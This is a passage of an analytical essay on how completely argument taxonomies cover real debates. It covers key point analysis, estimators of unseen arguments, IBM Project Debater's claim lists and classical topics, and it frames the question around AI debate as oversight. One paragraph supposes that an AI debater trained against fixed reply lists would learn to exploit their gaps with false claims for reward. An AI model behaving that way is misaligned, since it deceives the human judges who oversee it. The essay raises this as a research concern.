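Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, questioned the reference data. They studied three topics that were added to the dataset later, with key points and matches produced in the same way. Their annotators looked at all the arguments assigned to each key point and judged that only 68% expressed its reasoning. When the annotators removed key points that repeated one another, 53% of the key points remained. They also re-examined the arguments labelled as unmatched on one topic and found that only about a third had no suitable key point.

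Wrong matches make measured coverage too high, and overlooked matches make it too low. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't correct the figure, because an argument wrongly assigned to one key point may belong under another. The redundant key points also make the list seem almost twice as rich as it is to someone who counts entries. Shi and Cocarascu's results show that a coverage figure can be wrong by much more than its decimal places suggest, but they don't yield a corrected version of the 72.5%, because the study used few annotators and didn't re-examine the original 28 topics.

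### Coverage gained by saying less

The easiest way to increase coverage is to make the categories vaguer. For almost any motion, most opposing speeches contain something that fits under "the policy will not work." A list with that entry and "the policy will work" could score well on all three measures. But it would not help a debater decide what to say or help an analyst identify the specific arguments a speaker made.

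One way to quantify the loss is to measure how far an entry narrows down the possibilities. An entry that matches a share *p* of arguments provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, which is five bits if it matches one argument in 32 but only 0.07 bits if it matches 95% of them. Very narrow entries provide more information but match too few arguments. Bar-Haim and colleagues first tried to use the headlines of an online debate database as their key points, but dropped them because they varied greatly in specificity and covered few of the crowd's arguments.

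How general an entry should be depends on its purpose. In one of Shi and Cocarascu's examples, an annotator reduced five key points for compulsory vaccination to two, that it saves lives and that children should not suffer from preventable diseases. The annotator merged the point that vaccination protects other people into "saves lives". This may be fine in a summary, but in a debate, protecting others is the natural reply to someone who says parents should decide for their own children, and a debater who sees only "saves lives" gets no hint of it.

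The matching rule can introduce the same vagueness. Khosravani and colleagues warn that their measure may count the general point that vaccines can have side effects as covered when a summary mentions only one specific side effect. And if annotators or software must match every argument to an entry, coverage will always be 100%, but arguments that fit no entry will be matched wrongly. A stricter test would check whether people could work out the argument from the entry alone.

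### Coverage of what?

Coverage also depends on the reference list. The clearest demonstration concerns the topics of debates rather than the arguments in them. In *Topic Ontologies for Arguments*, Ajjour, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) used three reference sources to check which topics were covered by 31 collections of arguments that researchers use to train and test software. Two of the sources have both a broad and a detailed level.

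| Reference list | Topics | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's controversial issues, broad | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Debatepedia, a debate website | 89 | 87 | 98% |
| World Economic Forum, broad | 137 | 87 | 64% |
| Wikipedia's controversial issues, detailed | 748 | 285 | 38% |
| World Economic Forum, detailed | 822 | 77 | 9% |

The same collections cover all of one list and less than a tenth of another. Part of the difference comes from the level of detail, as the two Wikipedia rows show. The rest depends on who wrote the list. Anonymous web users contributed the debates on Debatepedia, which are mostly about familiar Western issues. Many of the collections also come from online debates. The World Economic Forum's experts chose subjects that often require specialist knowledge. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that existing collections focus on topics that anyone can easily approach.

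The same thing can happen with arguments. A taxonomy taken from student debates will probably cover the arguments in other student debates well, but it might cover far fewer of those in medical ethics journals.

### Counting arguments nobody has recorded

All these scores compare a list with some record, so an argument missing from both doesn't affect them. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live on an island but have seen only those they trapped. They use the rare species in the sample to estimate how many are missing from it.

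The first method is the Good–Turing estimate. Let *f*₁ be the number of distinct arguments that appear exactly once in a record of *n* mentions. The probability that the next mention will be an argument not yet in the record is about

unseen share ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*.

To see why, we can remove one mention from the record and check whether its argument appears among the rest. It will be missing only if it came up exactly once. If we do this for each of the *n* mentions in turn, the argument will be missing *f*₁ times. So *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that the next mention after *n* − 1 raises a new argument, which is nearly the same as the chance after *n*. If each mention is argument *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, both *f*₁/*n* and the chance after *n* − 1 mentions have expected value Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1).

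In the organ example, 12 arguments come up only once among the 40 mentions, so the unseen share is 12/40, or 30%. If the designers add all 17 unlisted arguments to their taxonomy, its coverage of the ten speeches rises to 100%, but they should expect it to cover only about 70% of the mentions in new speeches.

Forty mentions give only a rough estimate. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a result by the statistician Herbert Robbins that the mean squared error is at most about 1/*n*. For 40 mentions this allows a typical error of up to 16 percentage points. A stricter guarantee appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

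1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

At 95% confidence, the limit for 40 mentions is 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to ten points would take about 2,600 mentions. The guarantee is deliberately cautious, but anyone who estimates an unseen share from a few speeches should still report a wide margin of error.

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of distinct arguments rather than their share of mentions. It also uses *f*₂, the number that appear exactly twice:

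total distinct arguments ≈ *S* + *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂).

For the organ speeches this is 22 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 34, so about 12 arguments have yet to appear. In the simplest case, all the rare arguments are equally likely, and each would come up once on average in a record of this size. By chance, about 37% of them would not come up at all, 37% would come up once and 18% twice. The number missing would then equal the number seen once and be twice the number seen twice. The organ speeches fit this pattern, with 12 arguments seen once and 6 seen twice, which puts the number missing at 12.

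Chao1 gives a minimum, because more arguments will be missing if some rare ones are much less likely than others. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, points out that any coverage figure calculated from that minimum is a maximum. The five listed claims cover 23% of the arguments in the record but at most about 15% of the estimated 34. The formula also can't be used if no argument appears exactly twice. In that case *CONSIGN* (2025), a paper on image analysis, uses *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ (2(*f*₂ + 1)), which would give about 31 for the organ speeches.

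Many items can be missing even when the unseen share is small. *Estimating the number of species to attain sufficient representation* (2016) gives data for Shakespeare's works, which contain 884,647 words. Of the 31,534 distinct words, 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The unseen share is 1.6%, so a new page would contain few unfamiliar words, but Chao1 gives a lower bound of almost 24,000 missing words. If arguments follow the same pattern, a taxonomy could cover 98% of what people say and still omit many rare arguments, any of which might decide the debate for some judge.

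### When speeches are not random samples

Both methods assume that each mention is an independent draw from a fixed population of arguments, and that someone can reliably tell whether two mentions refer to the same argument. Neither assumption holds very well in real debates.

Mistakes about which arguments are the same have surprisingly large effects. Annotators who are too strict may treat two mentions of an argument as different because the wording differs. If this happens to three arguments that came up twice, it creates six apparent singletons, or arguments that came up only once. Annotators who are too lenient may merge six singletons into three arguments that each appear to have come up twice.

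| Matching | Distinct | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 12 | 6 | 30% | 34 |
| Three paraphrases missed | 25 | 18 | 3 | 45% | 79 |
| Six different arguments merged | 19 | 6 | 9 | 15% | 21 |

Three decisions in either direction move the estimate from 34 to 79 or 21, and Shi and Cocarascu's results suggest that errors on this scale should be expected. Lenient decisions are more dangerous because they make the record look nearly complete. If the categories are vague enough, every argument comes up many times, and both methods give an estimate of zero missing arguments.

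Speakers also rarely make the same argument twice in one speech, so their mentions are not independent. Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, studied this problem by paying online workers a cent for each item they named from a set, such as the US states. A worker who supplies many answers without repeating any makes the set look larger than it is. With only one worker, every answer is a singleton and the estimated size is infinite. In simulations the effect was minimal with more than nine or ten workers, but in practice a few enthusiasts often supply most of the answers. A few people also tend to dominate online arguments. In an experiment described in *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019), a few of the 52 students drove the discussion, which produced 197 arguments.

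One remedy is to limit how many singletons any one person can contribute, and Trushkowsky and colleagues found that this reduced the overestimates. Another is to count how many speeches each argument appears in, ignoring repetition within a speech. The Chao2 version of the estimator uses such counts, and *STADS* (2018) recommends it for estimating how many kinds of program behaviour have not yet been triggered by software tests. Neither remedy helps when speakers copy one another or avoid points that others have already made.

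A more basic limitation is that the estimate depends on who the speakers are. If all ten are students from one debating club, the estimate of 34 covers only arguments that such students would make. The missing 12 don't include arguments that nobody in the club would ever think of, or arguments that no human has thought of. These methods therefore measure only the part of the argument space that a certain group of speakers would eventually reach.

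Even within one group, some sets are too large to estimate. In Trushkowsky and colleagues' experiments, estimates for the 50 states settled near the right number after about 150 answers, before workers had named them all. Estimates for the 192 members of the United Nations were good on average but too high in some runs. For ice cream flavours, which are surely a closer match to arguments than states are, the estimate never settled because workers kept naming new ones. Trushkowsky and colleagues quote Good's own view from 1953 that one can usually find only a lower bound, since there may well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

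In such cases they suggest predicting how many new items a little more effort would bring. If *u* is the unseen share and *f*₀ the estimated number of missing items, then *m* further mentions should bring about

*f*₀ [1 − (1 − *u*/*f*₀)^*m*]

new ones. With *u* = 0.3 and *f*₀ = 12, ten more speeches with 40 mentions should produce about eight new arguments. Researchers can check this by recording the speeches. In the ice cream experiment, the formula predicted 35 new flavours from 200 further answers when there had already been 1,500, and workers supplied 39. At 1,000 answers it had been less accurate, predicting 35 when the actual number was 55.

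### Estimates for ideas and language models

Researchers have applied these methods to collections of ideas and to the output of language models, both of which are similar to arguments. Kornish and Ulrich (2009), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used repetition among 1,368 ideas to estimate how many ideas were possible. Ideas were seldom repeated, even on narrow subjects, which suggests that the number of possible ideas was large.

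Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, adapted this approach to GPT-4. They had it generate about 1,200 ideas per session for products that students might buy for under $50, and counted two ideas as the same if their similarity score was at least 0.8. From the number of repeats, they estimated that an ordinary prompt could produce about 3,700 different ideas, while a prompt that told the model to list ideas first and then make them bolder and more varied could produce about 4,700. As Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, these estimates describe what each prompt can produce, since changing the prompt can't change how many product ideas exist. The model also had all its earlier ideas in its context, which probably reduced repetition and made the estimates too high.

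*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports much more repetition. Of 4,000 research ideas from a language model, only 200 were distinct at the same threshold of 0.8. The studies used different subjects, instructions and similarity software, so a threshold that works in one may not work in another.

Other researchers estimate how many answers a model could give but hasn't yet given. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked models to list things such as mathematical theorems and diseases, and used the rare answers to estimate how many more they could list. The models typically listed only 20–50% of the estimated total, and including the estimated unlisted items changed which models ranked highest. A single request for arguments may likewise produce only a fraction of those a model can generate.

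Small samples remain a problem. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. The simplest Good–Turing version divides the number of distinct meanings seen by one minus the unseen share. If every answer has a different meaning, this divides by zero, so the paper combines the estimate with another method. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) also uses a combined method and finds the largest improvements when there are very few answers.

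*Argument Collapse* (2026) uses a "unique rate" to compare how varied essays by people and language models are. This rate is the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in the group. For a whole group, it is the same calculation as *f*₁/*n*, so under the assumptions above it would also estimate how often the next essay's argument would be new.

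## How much did Project Debater's lists cover?

The best-documented test of a fixed argument list predates large language models. IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012 and had it debate a champion on stage in 2019. The project's researchers published their lists, recordings of human speeches, and counts of how often the two matched.

The New Yorker's *The Limits of Political Debate* (2021) traces the main list to a remark in 2016. By then the system was good at finding facts and claims in newspapers, but a debate champion who advised the team pointed out that it didn't think like a debater. He saw banning prostitution and banning alcohol as the same debate, and would use nearly the same arguments for both. His colleague Dan Lahav, a computer scientist and former debating champion, thought that 50 to 70 types of argument, few enough for experts to write out by hand, would do for almost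 any motion.

### Classes of principled arguments

Bilu and colleagues call their themes classes of principled arguments, and write each one as a pair

*c* = (*A*, *M*),

where *M* is a set of motions and *A* is a set of arguments that would be plausible for any of them. They limited *A* to two short claims. In the clean energy class, one claim is that humanity must embrace clean energy to fight climate change, and the other is that ecological concerns put further strain on the economy. Most people would accept both, so the two sides usually disagree about which matters more.

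The people writing the list included a theme only if they could find two concise claims that took opposing sides on it and think of at least three motions it applied to that were not too similar. Requiring three motions keeps out arguments that work in only one debate, but requiring opposing claims also keeps out some common arguments. For example, debaters often argue that a policy will provoke a backlash and defeat its own purpose. The reason for the backlash depends on the policy, and Bilu and colleagues found it difficult to phrase an opposing claim without that context.

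The pressure argument against organ sales could probably have passed both tests. It also applies to assisted dying and commercial surrogacy, and it has an opposing claim, that people are better off with more options. So the tests don't explain why it is missing from the lists.

Two annotators wrote about 60 classes after looking at 100 motions, and two of the paper's authors then cut the list to 37 to avoid redundancy and make labelling easier. Labelling took a lot of work because the annotators judged every class against every motion, about 25,000 decisions for the eventual 689 motions. But how easy a list is to label is unrelated to how much its arguments matter.

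Of the first 100 motions, 92 fitted at least one class. The annotators had written the classes with those motions in mind, so they also tested the classes on 589 new motions, and 503 (85%) fitted. The drop is small, so the themes do recur across debates. On average, each of the 689 motions fitted 1.95 classes. A class normally contains one claim for each side, so a debater could expect to have about two listed claims to use.

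In the IBM team's tutorial *Advances in Debating Technologies*, Slonim (2021) gives the coverage goal as "Most motions belong to at least one class". The list met this goal, which is a hit rate as the previous section uses the term.

A list can cover a theme but omit the best-known argument about it. In the black market class, the only claim against bans is that prohibition is counterproductive and increases demand. It does not mention an unsafe or criminal trade.

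Some of the classes are also very broad. The largest, Conservatism, fits 211 motions, and its claims are that the current system works and that it is time to try something new. Fixable, which covers whether to repair or abolish something flawed, fits 207. Bilu and colleagues knew that a class about whether the policy will work would cover essentially every policy motion. But their Framework class is close to that, since it claims that the thing under debate works efficiently or that it fails to achieve its goals.

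### Listed claims in real speeches

To find out whether people use these claims, the team checked 184 recorded speeches by experienced debaters who didn't know about the classes. For each speech, annotators marked whether the speaker made each claim from the matching classes explicitly, implicitly or not at all.

At least one listed claim appeared in 87% of the speeches, but an explicit one appeared in only 10%. Without the three most general classes (Conservatism, Fixable and Framework), the 87% falls to 62%. The 184 speeches exclude those on motions that matched no class. The full collection has 200 speeches, and counting the other 16 as misses would lower the 87% to 80%.

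Nearly all the matches were therefore implicit, and it is easy to find a general claim implied in a speech. For example, anyone who opposes a change can be taken to imply that the current system works. As a check, the annotators also judged claims from the opposing side and marked only 5% of them as present. This shows that they could tell which side a speaker was on, but it is weaker evidence that they could tell apart two arguments for the same side, which is necessary for measuring coverage.

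### Fifty-five claims with ready-made replies

A debater also has to answer the other side. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2019) describes a list of general claims an opponent might make, each with a reply written in advance. An experienced competitive debater wrote 39 pairs without seeing the motions the team would test them on. The researchers edited these and added the opposites of some claims, which brought the total to 55. For example, if the opponent claims that the policy is good for the economy, the reply is that the economy can't be the only consideration and that the harms outweigh any economic benefit. Software fills in the name of the policy.

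They tested the list on all 200 speeches in the same collection. On average, 16.2 of its claims were relevant to a speech and supported the speaker's side. Speakers made 41% of these relevant claims, 7% explicitly and 34% implicitly, although the totals in the paper's summary give 46%. Every speech contained at least one claim from the list. By comparison, 86.5% of the speeches contained a claim written for their topic on iDebate, a curated website of debate arguments.

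It may seem surprising that general claims did better than specific ones, but the number of claims explains most of it. iDebate supplied only 4.4 candidates per speech, and speakers made 1.8 of them, which is also 41%. If a speaker makes each candidate claim independently with probability 0.41, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.59^4.4 ≈ 90% for iDebate, and 1 − 0.59^16.2 > 99.9% for the general list.

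So a longer list can reach a perfect hit rate even if its claims are no more likely to come up.

Some of the matches reveal little about a speech, because they can be predicted without reading it. When Orbach and colleagues tried to detect the claims automatically, software that compared each claim with the sentences of a speech scored 0.64 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. A program that ignored the speech and picked the claims that speakers make most often scored 0.78. Five claims made up 77% of the fifth of its predictions that it was most confident about.

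Annotators judged 87% of the replies plausible in the context of a speech that made the matching claim. Most of the others didn't suit the topic. In a debate on goal-line technology in football, for example, the reply to a claim about future problems was that governments have an obligation to their citizens in the here and now. The claim matched, but the person who wrote the reply had assumed a debate about government policy.

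Orbach and colleagues expected their list to be incomplete. They write that "many of the claims made in the text would not appear" in it, and that the aim is to rebut only some arguments.

### Claims mined from the news

The team also tried making a new list for each motion. Lavee, Orbach and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Effective Rebuttal*, searched billions of sentences from news articles for claims that the opponent might make. Their software retrieved sentences related to the motion, ranked them by how likely they were to contain a claim, extracted the exact words of the claim and worked out which side it supported. A filter then removed claims that named people or places and claims of more than ten words, which might contain more than one idea.

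This list can include arguments the designers never thought of, but it is complete before the opponent speaks. According to Slonim's tutorial, one advantage of the rebuttal system is that the designers know all its potential responses in advance.

Mining produced candidate claims for 93.5% of 200 motions, while the existing iDebate data had candidates for 39%. iDebate did much better in the earlier comparison because its 50 motions came from iDebate. Any curated list is likely to look better on the topics its editors chose.

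Lavee and colleagues then recorded two speeches against each motion. When annotators checked a mined claim against a speech, they found it 34.7% of the time, and found it stated explicitly 5.6% of the time. At least one mined claim appeared in 87.3% of the speeches, but more than half of the claims didn't appear in any speech. The arguments in newspapers evidently differ somewhat from those debaters make, so debaters probably also make many arguments that this kind of search doesn't find.

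### What share of the speakers' arguments was listed?

Let *L* be the listed claims that could apply to a speech, and *S* the arguments that the speaker makes. The overlap, *L* ∩ *S*, contains the listed claims that the speaker makes. All three studies report how often this overlap contains at least one claim, and they also report

share of listed claims used = |*L* ∩ *S*| ÷ |*L*|.

Argument coverage has the same numerator but a different denominator:

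argument coverage = |*L* ∩ *S*| ÷ |*S*|.

The annotators looked for each listed claim in a speech, but nobody recorded the speaker's other arguments, so the size of *S* is unknown.

| List | Speeches with a match | Listed claims used | Speakers' arguments listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 classes | 87% of 184 | 66% | Not measured |
| 55 general claims | 100% of 200 | 41% | Not measured |
| Mined claims | 87.3% of 400 | 34.7% | Not measured |

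The average speech contained 6.7 of the 55 general claims. If a speaker made ten arguments and each claim matched a different one, coverage would be 67%. If the speaker made 20, it would be 34%. Speeches averaged about 29 sentences, so either is possible, and the first two columns of the table would be the same in both cases. The key-point study by Bar-Haim and colleagues avoided this problem because its annotators started with the arguments and looked for a match on the list.

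Two of the studies used the same collection of speeches, so their results give a rough upper limit on how much the 37 classes covered. Annotators checked 400 claims on the speakers' side across 184 speeches and found 66% of them in the speeches, or about 1.4 per speech. For the general list, the figure was 6.7 per speech. If those 6.7 were all different arguments, the 37 classes covered at most about a fifth of what the speakers argued, despite a hit rate of 87%. The limit would be higher if several general claims described the same argument, and lower if speakers also made arguments missing from the general list, as Orbach and colleagues expected.

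Software also has to match each motion to the right class of claims. If it picks the wrong class, the claims that fit the motion go unused even though they are on the list. For the half of the motions where the confidence of Bilu and colleagues' software was highest, its first choice of class was right 86% of the time. Without the three general classes, this fell to 75%.

### The live debate of 2019

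The full system used mined arguments as well as the classes. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) report that mined arguments made up 41.8% of its words across 78 test motions, and texts from the hand-edited collection of general arguments made up 27%. Most of the rest was rebuttal and stock phrases. By then the collection was much larger than two claims per class and included quotations, examples and replies. Slonim speaks of "thousands" of expert-written elements in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*.

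Each source filled gaps in the other. On telemedicine, the general collection could supply the point that people always worry about new technologies, which a search for sentences about telemedicine would miss. But general arguments could not make up for a lack of specific ones. In a separate test on 36 motions, the system produced an average of 1,496 words on the motions where it did best and 793 where it did worst, and the biggest difference was in the amount of mined material. On one motion, the software chose unsuitable classes and filled the speeches with irrelevant general arguments.

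On 11 February 2019, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world universities championship, in San Francisco on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute closing statement. The motion was not in the system's training data, but according to Slonim's tutorial, the team chose it partly for its chances of producing a meaningful debate, so it was not a random test of what the lists covered.

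Project Debater cited research finding that preschool improves health and reduces poverty and crime. Natarajan knew that he couldn't compete with a database of 400 million articles, so he accepted the evidence and disputed what followed from it. He argued that governments can't pay for everything that is good for society, and that in a country like the United States, more spending on health care might do more good. CNN (2019) reported that he also argued that some families would still be unable to afford preschool.

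Support for the motion fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. The winner was whoever gained more votes, so Natarajan won. This rule favoured him, because Slonim and colleagues point out that their system had only 21% of the audience left to win over, while Natarajan had 87%.

The debate gives some support to the idea of a fixed list, because it suggests that a debater can beat a machine with arguments that would fit on one. Natarajan's main argument, that there are better ways to use public funds, appears under Subsidies in Bilu and colleagues' 37 classes. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who watched a recording for The New Yorker, said that Natarajan had "rolled out standard objections", such as that the policy would be wasteful and have unintended consequences.

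He also argued that preschool could psychologically damage a child who realised that other children were cleverer. None of the 37 classes covers this argument. The New Yorker's writer thought it ridiculous, and leaving it out of a list would probably matter little.

Having an argument on its list also didn't ensure that Project Debater could answer it. CNN's reporter thought the system's rebuttal sounded more like a continuation of its opening speech, and that it saved its best counterarguments for the end. To answer Natarajan properly, the system needed to compare the benefits of preschool with those of other spending. A general claim about public funds raises that issue but isn't enough to determine which spending does more good.

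### Is it enough to argue from commonplaces?

Bilu and colleagues defend general arguments on principle, not only because they save time. Following a tradition in rhetoric, they argue that an effective speaker starts from what the audience already accepts and only then moves to what is controversial, so the most original premise is often a poor place to start. Orbach and colleagues add that a system can reply usefully to a speech without answering every argument in it.

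This defence is convincing for competitive debating. Natarajan won largely with familiar arguments, and Project Debater did respectably with a mixture of general and mined ones. Crowd annotators who read its speeches gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for "decent performance" on 50 of the 78 test motions.

Oversight has a different purpose. The judge needs to learn something that the debaters know and the judge doesn't, but a commonplace is by definition something most people already accept. In an example from Bilu and colleagues, a debater argues for more use of solar energy by combining the general claim that humanity must embrace clean energy with the premise that solar energy is clean. The list supplies only the general claim. The new information has to come from the other premise, which depends on the motion, and a mistake or lie there would need a specific answer. Similarly,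 in the holiday debate described by Irving and colleagues, Alice objects to Bali because the passport wouldn't arrive in time, which the judge could not have learned from a general claim that some plans are impractical.

Answering only some arguments is not a problem in itself. Irving and colleagues also expect each debater to raise only the most important point, and one flaw can be enough to defeat a case. But their debater chooses that point after hearing the opponent. The people who write a list of ready-made replies decide in advance which points the system can answer, and they may leave out the decisive one. In the organ debate, a system could give good replies about individual freedom and medical risk but not answer the claim that a ban must harm poor people because they would choose to sell.

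The human speakers in these tests also had no reason to look for gaps in the lists. The debaters whom Bilu and colleagues studied didn't know that the classes existed, and Natarajan had not seen Project Debater in action before the match. An AI debater that trains against a fixed list of replies would have many chances to find false claims that the list can't answer, and it would earn rewards for using them. The hit rates from 2019 are therefore weak evidence of how well such a list would work against an opponent that had learned its gaps.

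## Could any taxonomy be complete in principle?

The IBM team could have missed fewer of the speakers' arguments by adding more claims to its list. Whether any list could be long enough depends on what it is needed for.

A taxonomy is complete in form if every argument falls into at least one of its categories. It is complete in content if a debater could use it to come up with every particular argument. Completeness of form is easy to achieve. For example, every argument about organ sales either mentions money or doesn't, so those two categories cover them all. But nobody could use those categories to come up with the pressure argument.

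Even if a taxonomy has a category for every possible argument, a debater can't derive a particular argument from its category alone, because each category contains many arguments. Similarly, a library's shelf marks can classify every book, including books that nobody has written yet, but a shelf mark doesn't contain enough information to write the book.

### Lists gathered from practice

Greek teachers of rhetoric before Aristotle mostly treated a *topos*, or topic, as a finished formula for a certain stage of a speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle objected that making pupils learn ready-made arguments was like claiming to teach shoemaking but only handing out shoes. His own topics are headings that can each cover many different arguments.

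One chapter of Aristotle's *Rhetoric* lists 28 topics for general use. *The Common Topic in Aristotle's Rhetoric* (Braet 2005) reconstructs how a speaker would use one of them, the topic of the more and the less. Its principle is that if something doesn't happen where it is more likely, it won't happen where it is less likely. Suppose an Athenian wants to argue that his city can't win a war. Using this topic, he would present victory as the less likely case and look for a more likely one that failed. He might recall that another city with a stronger army failed to conquer the same enemy, but he can't learn that from the topic. At this point, Braet writes, "the speaker is on his own", and needs to know both the subject and what his audience will accept.

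Aristotle seems to have collected these 28 topics from the practice of public speaking, including actual speeches, so there is little reason to expect them to be exhaustive. Cicero later worked with 20. The schemes in Walton, Reed and Macagno's book also describe common practice. *A Means-End Classification Of Argumentation Schemes* (2014) calls them a tentative account of the most typical arguments, and shows that a single scheme can omit closely related inferences. Given that fever causes fast breathing, one can argue from fever to fast breathing, from normal breathing to no fever, from fast breathing to a possible fever, from no fever to probably normal breathing, or by comparison with one's own last fever. The scheme for argument from cause to effect describes only the first of these five.

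Walton himself found an argument that the list didn't cover. In *Argument Invention with the Carneades Argumentation System*, Walton and Gordon (2017) diagram the reasoning in an 1898 Idaho court case and find that one argument "does not fit any known scheme". They include it anyway, assuming that its three premises jointly support its conclusion.

### Categories built by combination

Another way to build a taxonomy is to choose a few properties that every argument has and combine their possible values. The best-developed example is the Periodic Table of Arguments, by the argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans. In *Four Basic Argument Forms*, Wagemans (2019) derives its main divisions from four assumptions:

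- An argument consists of a conclusion and one premise.
- Each of these has a subject and a predicate.
- A speaker can state a proposition plainly or add that it "is true".
- A premise supports a conclusion only if the two share exactly one term.

| Form | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order predicate | *a* is *X* because *a* is *Y* | The suspect was driving fast, because he left rubber on the road |
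| First-order subject | *a* is *X* because *b* is *X* | Cycling on the grass is forbidden, because walking on it is |
| Second-order predicate | *q* is true because *q* is *Z* | We use only 10% of our brain, because Einstein said so |
| Second-order subject | *q* is true because *r* is true | He must have gone to the pub, because the interview is cancelled |

The case for exhaustiveness is that a premise and conclusion can share only their subject, only their predicate, both or neither. If they share only one, the argument has one of the two first-order forms. In the pub argument they share neither, which seems to break the fourth assumption. Wagemans therefore adds "is true" to both, so that they share a predicate. This step also covers circular arguments, where the premise repeats the conclusion. The argument from Einstein's authority needs "is true" only in its conclusion, because its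 premise is already about the whole of *q*.

The table then divides each form by whether the conclusion and the premise state a fact, a value or a policy. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 types, though some cells are empty, as Kraus (2024) notes in *One-Premise Arguments*.

This derivation works if one accepts its assumptions, but "*q* is true because *r* is true" places no condition on *q* or *r*, so any statement can support any other under that heading. Wagemans identifies the link in the pub argument as "either the interview is not cancelled or he went to the pub", which restates the inference without explaining it. The form that makes the table exhaustive is therefore much like a residual category. A later article on the table, *How to identify an argument type?*, includes the link between premise and conclusion, which it calls the lever, as a third parameter. A debater learns more from levers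 such as cause, analogy and authority, but the derivation of the four forms doesn't limit the number of possible levers.

The assumptions are also open to dispute. In *Commentary on Constructing a Periodic Table of Arguments*, Xie (2016) argued against an earlier version of the table on the grounds that many arguments need several premises together. One of Xie's examples is the argument that capital punishment is desirable because it deters crime and deterring crime is good. A defender of the table can treat the second premise as the lever, or join the two premises with "and". Both moves keep the table complete, but joining the premises hides from a critic that there are two claims to attack. Xie also suspected that some familiar schemes belong in more than one cell. For example, an argument from authority can support a prediction about the economy or the advice to take a medicine. This makes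 the table less tidy, but it doesn't show that any argument is missing.

In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues tested both designs on 505 inferences from the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Annotators labelled every inference once with Walton's schemes and once with Wagemans's types, and used "default inference" for those that didn't fit.

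| Taxonomy | Categories | Left as default inference | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walton's schemes | 60 | 14 | 97% |
| Wagemans's types | 36 | 85 | 83% |

The table designed to be exhaustive left six times as many inferences unclassified. Visser and colleagues explain that many inferences had several premises, which the table isn't designed for, and that annotators marked an inference as a default if even one answer about it was unclear. The annotators also never used the second-order subject form. Their guidelines reserved "second-order" for premises about the conclusion as a whole or about someone's having said something, so they couldn't use the step that makes the theory exhaustive.

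The 97% coverage for Walton's schemes shows that a list gathered from practice can classify nearly all ordinary political arguments by form, although the annotators sometimes simplified a scheme or applied only part of it to make it fit. But the most common label, argument from example, covered 81 inferences, and no one could have worked out any of the 81 examples from the label alone.

### Does every objection have a target on the list?

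A list of attack types seems more likely to be complete, because an argument has few parts. ASPIC+ is a formal system that builds arguments from statements and inference rules, then uses Dung's method to decide which arguments to accept. As Walton and Gordon describe it, ASPIC+ allows attacks on a premise, on the inference (called undercutters) or on the conclusion, the same three that Helen could make on Bob's argument about the bear tracks.

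These three types cover every possible target, because an argument in ASPIC+ has no other parts. Other models of argument have different parts. For example, *TRACE* also records a qualifier, which states how strongly the speaker holds the conclusion. Someone who objects that the evidence supports "probably" but not "certainly" is attacking the qualifier. ASPIC+ could treat this as an attack on the conclusion only if the conclusion included the word "certainly".

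In another model, the division between premises and conclusion disappears. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, treat an argument as something that rules out a combination of beliefs. Take three propositions:

- *P*₁: Poor people would choose to sell a kidney.
- *P*₂: Nobody is worse off for having an option that they would choose.
- *P*₃: A ban on sales harms poor people.

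"*P*₁ and *P*₂, therefore *P*₃" and "*P*₁ and not *P*₃, therefore not *P*₂" both rule out believing *P*₁ and *P*₂ while denying *P*₃. Handfield and colleagues count them as the same argument. Rippon, who denies *P*₂, attacks a premise of the first but agrees with the conclusion of the second. If a speaker leaves *P*₂ unstated, as people usually do, Rippon's objection becomes an attack on the inference from *P*₁ to *P*₃. The objection has a place in the taxonomy in every case, but its label depends on how the argument is worded.

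An objection to the motion itself is a harder test. A critic might call the choice between a ban and a market false, because the state could forbid sales but compensate donors for lost wages. This critic need not disagree with any argument that either side has made. ASPIC+ can represent the objection if someone first adds to both sides' arguments the hidden premise that a ban and a market are the only options, and then attacks that premise. However, the attack weakens both sides, and a judge who must choose between legalising and banning sales cannot reflect it in the verdict.

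A debater may also object to the category an argument is given. Suppose a system files the pressure argument under Coercion, and the debater who made the argument replies that the label is wrong. This reply doesn't attack any of the opponent's premises, inferences or conclusions. The designers could allow for it by treating "this argument belongs under Coercion" as a claim that debaters can attack. But the system would then have to label that attack too, and someone could dispute the new label. The taxonomy can cover each of these disputes, but only if the designers let debaters argue about the taxonomy itself.

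### Can critical questions be complete?

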